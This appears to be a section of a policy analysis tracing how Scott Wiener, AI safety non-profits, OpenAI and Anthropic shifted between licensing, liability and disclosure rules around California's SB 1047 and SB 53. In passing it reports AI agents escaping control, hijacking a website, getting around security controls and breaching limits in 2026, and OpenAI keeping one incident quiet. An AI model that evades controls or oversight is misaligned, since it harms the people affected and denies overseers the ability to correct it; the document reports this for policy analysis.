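In an episode of the podcast *Scaling Laws* published three weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener said that a series of dinners with people from AI companies and start-ups who worried about relying on voluntary pledges had persuaded him to act (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025). He published an outline at the end of the 2023 legislative session, about six months before SB 1047, and texted it to investors and technology executives, but almost nobody replied. He described the outline as largely consistent with SB 1047, so he had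 apparently chosen an approach without licenses at about the time that Blumenthal and Hawley were proposing a federal licensing regime.

He explained the later change by saying that SB 1047 was a liability law and "that didn't fly," so SB 53 is a transparency law. He started SB 53 with the two least controversial parts of SB 1047 and waited for the report from Newsom's experts before adding more. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* calls SB 53 a "much weaker bill" and notes that the experts' report contained no serious discussion of legal liability.

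Senator Scott Wiener publicized what he had given up. When he announced the 2025 amendments on social media, he ended one message with "No liability", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. That September, his office repeated that the bill imposed no new liability for harm caused by AI systems.

This looks like a concession, because Wiener dropped a provision that opponents had attacked and made sure they noticed. But he didn't agree they had been right. On the podcast he complained that the heads of the major AI companies had promised safety testing to Congress and the White House, then hated the idea of putting it into law. He said polls had shown support for SB 1047 approaching 80 percent, including one that supporters and opponents ran together. Kevin Frazier, one of the hosts, doubted that polls about AI mean much, but Wiener evidently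 thought he had lost the governor's support but not the public's.

He made a modest case for disclosure. He expected few companies to admit to having no safety policy, because the public would react badly. That understates his own law, which requires large developers to have one. He also said he wouldn't want Congress to override state laws with a "watered-down" federal one.

It is unclear whether Scott Wiener wants the duty of care back. In October 2025 he had no specific AI plans for the following year. *Scott Wiener's Tech Platform* (2026), from his congressional campaign, promises "common sense guard rails on AI development", which could describe SB 1047 or SB 53. After the attacks of July 2026 he defended SB 53, but by September he considered its failure to cover them a mistake. Correcting that mistake would improve a disclosure law without bringing back the duty of care. His own account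 points to a tactical retreat, but he has not yet tried to reverse it.

### The non-profits

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund sponsored SB 1047, and on the day of the veto it joined the other sponsors in promising to keep working for a strong law. It was not one of SB 53's three sponsors. In September 2026 it signed the letter asking Congress for government standards and compulsory audits. Its demands were strong both times, which fits a tactical retreat, but there is little evidence of what it thought in between. It may not have retreated, and may have just left SB 53 to others.

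Encode sponsored both bills, and Sunny Gandhi spoke for Encode both times. In 2024 he said the veto would not stop the campaign. In 2025 he called the new bill's passage "a notable win for California and the AI industry as a whole" and said its flexible framework would be essential as AI progressed (Lima-Strong, 2025, *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*).

Gandhi's praise of disclosure on its merits is weak evidence of a change of belief, because sponsors nearly always praise a bill they have just passed, and complimenting the industry made sense with a governor who had worried about innovation. Encode then signed the September 2026 letter, whose signatories argued that companies had not been fully open about losing control of their models. That argument fits both an organization that had learned something from the incidents and one that had wanted stronger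 rules all along. A tactical retreat is more likely, because Encode had backed a duty of care in 2024 and Gandhi's later statements don't disown it.

The Center for AI Policy did not abandon licensing. Its 2024 model bill would have required permits for advanced AI, and it was still working on that bill when it ran out of money. According to *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*, a post by a former staff member on the Effective Altruism Forum, the Center promoted the licensing regime while drafting smaller bills on whistleblowers, cybersecurity and safety planning, which it considered "more politically viable". Its staff held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff in two years, and three congressional offices accepted its changes to their draft bills.

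After traditional donors turned him down, Green-Lowe, the Center's director, asked readers for money, saying that the Center would otherwise have to close. It did close, and according to the Center for AI Policy's *AI Policy Weekly #77*, a staff member used its last normal week to finish estimating what the model bill would cost the government and companies.

The Center's closure is the clearest example of a movement's demands changing without the people who made them changing their minds. The former staff member goes too far in saying that it left no advocacy organization focused on developing and promoting strong AI safety legislation. By October 2025 the Future of Life Institute was campaigning for a ban on superintelligence, and one of its founders had published a licensing plan, though that plan was an essay and the Center had offered a complete bill.

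The former staff member says several people familiar with the funding mostly blamed the Center's own mistakes, such as hiring too quickly, and that two founding team members left early. That doesn't show donors had rejected licensing. The post also estimates that less than 3 percent of AI safety funding goes to advocacy of any kind. Its writer has an obvious interest in blaming donors, so the admission about the Center's mistakes is more believable than the complaint about donors.

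### The authors of the 2023 paper, and Winter and Bullock

Anderljung and Anton Korinek, who both worked on the 2023 white paper that set out the case for licensing, returned to the subject in Lawfare in January 2024. They welcomed President Biden's reporting requirements but said these "won't be enough". They asked what would happen if the Commerce Department learned that a company was about to release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. The government had emergency powers, rules against unfair business practices and controls on information about weapons, but none were designed for such a case. SB 53 has the same problem.

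Anderljung and Korinek still listed a licensing regime for releasing models, and possibly for developing them, among the ways to make companies comply. For the riskiest systems, they thought a company might have to convince a regulator that the risk was acceptable. They thought the regulator should not have to prove a model unsafe before blocking it, because companies have far more technical expertise than regulators. Anthropic's draft bill of 2026 would put much of that burden of proof on the government.

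They also repeated the 2023 paper's answer to the critique about market concentration, which was to subsidize smaller developers and act against abuses of market power. So they took that critique seriously without giving up licensing.

Anderljung's work on the April 2024 reporting proposal was not a change of belief, because the 2023 paper had already recommended reporting as a first step. Both publications came before the veto, so neither shows how the two authors reacted to it, and they aren't evidence of what all the other advocates believed.

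Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock favor disclosure both "on the merits" and because it is "more politically realistic, at least in the short term". They reject a licensing regime, like the one for medicines, that would let companies develop only systems already proven safe. They doubt that restricting AI in democracies would make a catastrophe less likely in the long run, since research would almost certainly continue in authoritarian states. They add that powerful AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic.

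They save the political argument for readers whom the other arguments haven't persuaded. People who believe in disclosure and people making a tactical retreat can therefore support the same law, and their votes don't show which reason they had.

Winter and Bullock also say that substantive regulation could become necessary, and politically inevitable, if transformative AI is imminent and serious dangers are appearing. Bullock was applying that view, not changing it, when he called Anthropic's draft bill reasonable in October 2026. Nothing in their essay suggests that either of them had ever favored licensing. Their example is better evidence that people with different views had become prominent than that anyone had changed position.

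### OpenAI

Companies' changes of position need a separate explanation because companies want revenue as well as safety, and the rule that suits a company can change from year to year. Of the companies, OpenAI has changed its position the most.

| Date | OpenAI's position | The company's situation |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Altman proposes an agency that could grant and revoke licenses | OpenAI was at the front of the field, and the licenses would have covered only future models |
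| August 2024 | It opposes SB 1047, which required no license | The bill might soon have covered its newest models |
| May 2025 | Altman calls prior approval "disastrous" | A new president wanted fewer rules and faster growth |
| September 2025 | It welcomes SB 53 without having championed it | It had already published a safety plan |
| September 2026 | It asks Congress for mandatory rules, including safety tests before release | Its agents had escaped, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public |

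In March, after interviewing Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Axios (2025) reported that top AI companies had gone from "begging for regulation" to talking confidently about the policies they needed to grow and beat China.

Two months later, Altman appeared before the Senate Commerce Committee. Senator Ted Cruz asked how harmful it would be to follow the European Union and require heavy-handed government approval in advance (Lima-Strong 2025, *Transcript*). Cruz cited SB 1047 as an American imitation of the EU's approach and said it had been "overwhelmingly defeated", although both houses of the California legislature had passed it. Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous." He argued that good models depend on computing power, algorithms and data, and that restricting any of these would push people toward products from other countries. Microsoft's president,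 Brad Smith, agreed and also warned against state approval requirements.

When Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said no. He said some policy was good, but that as he had learned more about how the world works, he had become "more afraid that it could go too far". This is the nearest he came to claiming a change of belief, but he didn't say what he had learned. He also risked nothing by making the claim, because Schatz had just remarked that nobody on the committee, not even the Democrats, was proposing approval on the European model.

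In 2023 Altman wanted licenses only for models above a high threshold, whereas Cruz asked him about a heavy-handed system for AI in general. A defender could say this means Altman contradicted himself less than the headlines suggested, but he could easily have made that distinction himself and didn't. Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) set the two hearings side by side. The main guess in thezvi's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* was that he was representing his business and fitting in with the mood.

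OpenAI's tone changed again in 2026. On 2 September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick interviewed Altman at a G20 meeting in North Carolina. Altman called the government's voluntary review of OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). A week later, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national regulation based on what models can do, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*.

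Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, lists the company's requests:

- common protocols for testing and independent assessment
- stronger cybersecurity requirements
- clear rules on reporting incidents
- mandatory monitoring for models that act against their makers' intentions
- prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls
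- mandatory alignment evaluations, which test whether a model does what its makers intend, as a gate before release

The last request would effectively be a license if an official decides whether a model has passed, but only a compulsory test if the company decides. Stanciuc's list leaves this open and includes no agency like the one Altman proposed in 2023. OpenAI also backed four California bills, two of which Newsom signed that week. The company calls its approach "reverse federalism", in which states build a common standard that Congress can later adopt.

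OpenAI said it had not endorsed some of the California bills before but had reconsidered because of "the recent jump in capabilities", according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. This explanation is plausible because OpenAI had just named Astra its first model at the "critical" level of cyber ability, and Altman had said in 2023 that strict rules should wait for more capable models.

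Critics see self-interest at every stage. In 2023 they said licenses would protect OpenAI's lead, and Stanciuc writes that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. Self-interest can explain supporting a rule, opposing it and supporting it again, so it works better as a prediction that a company will back rules that burden it little. OpenAI's support for licenses on future models in 2023 and its opposition to SB 1047 in 2024 fit that prediction. The 2026 list fits it less well. According to the Reuters report, OpenAI officials had learned weeks earlier that the company's agents had hijacked a German website, and had kept it quiet. The written notice that OpenAI now wanted Congress to require would probably have prevented that secrecy.

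But asking for a costly rule is easier when some rule looks likely anyway, and a company preparing to sell shares has a reason to seem well regulated. Altman's 2025 remark doesn't show a settled change of belief either, because OpenAI was asking for tests before release only sixteen months later. OpenAI's positions have followed the politics of each year more closely than any of the three explanations would predict. The exception is its consistent preference for national rules, which it expressed even when it welcomed SB 53 as a path toward "harmonization with the federal government".

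### Anthropic

Anthropic's position has moved less, and the company explained part of the change in advance. In August 2024 it wanted stronger incentives alongside disclosure, and thought the state might be ready to prescribe good practice within two or three years. Its draft bill, which included a power to suspend models, reached lawmakers 26 months later. On this reading, Anthropic thought rules should come in a certain order and kept roughly to its own timetable.

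Anthropic's July 2025 proposal is harder to classify, because it dropped stronger liability and the company did not say why. Anthropic's objection to rigid government standards is an argument against detailed rules, not against stronger liability. The House had voted two months earlier to block most state AI laws for a decade, so stronger liability had little chance in Washington. Leaving it out looks like a tactical retreat.

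Critics can point out that the rules Anthropic supports tend to suit it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in an interview for KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* that SB 53 would force companies to be transparent about how they test for catastrophic risks, which he said Anthropic "actually already does".

Collin McCune, head of government affairs at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, made a broader version of this complaint when Newsom signed SB 53. Lima-Strong reported him as saying that regulating how companies develop AI risked squeezing out start-ups and "entrenching the biggest players". The objection is weak against SB 53, because the law's main duties spare start-ups with little revenue. But it shows that dropping the duty of care did not satisfy everyone who had attacked SB 1047, as a successful concession should have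 done.

Anthropic clearly reversed itself on only one subject, court orders, between its objections to SB 1047 and its 2026 draft. The breaches by its own models that year would be a good reason to change its mind, but so would a wish to prevent another suspension like the one in June. The terms of the draft fit either motive.
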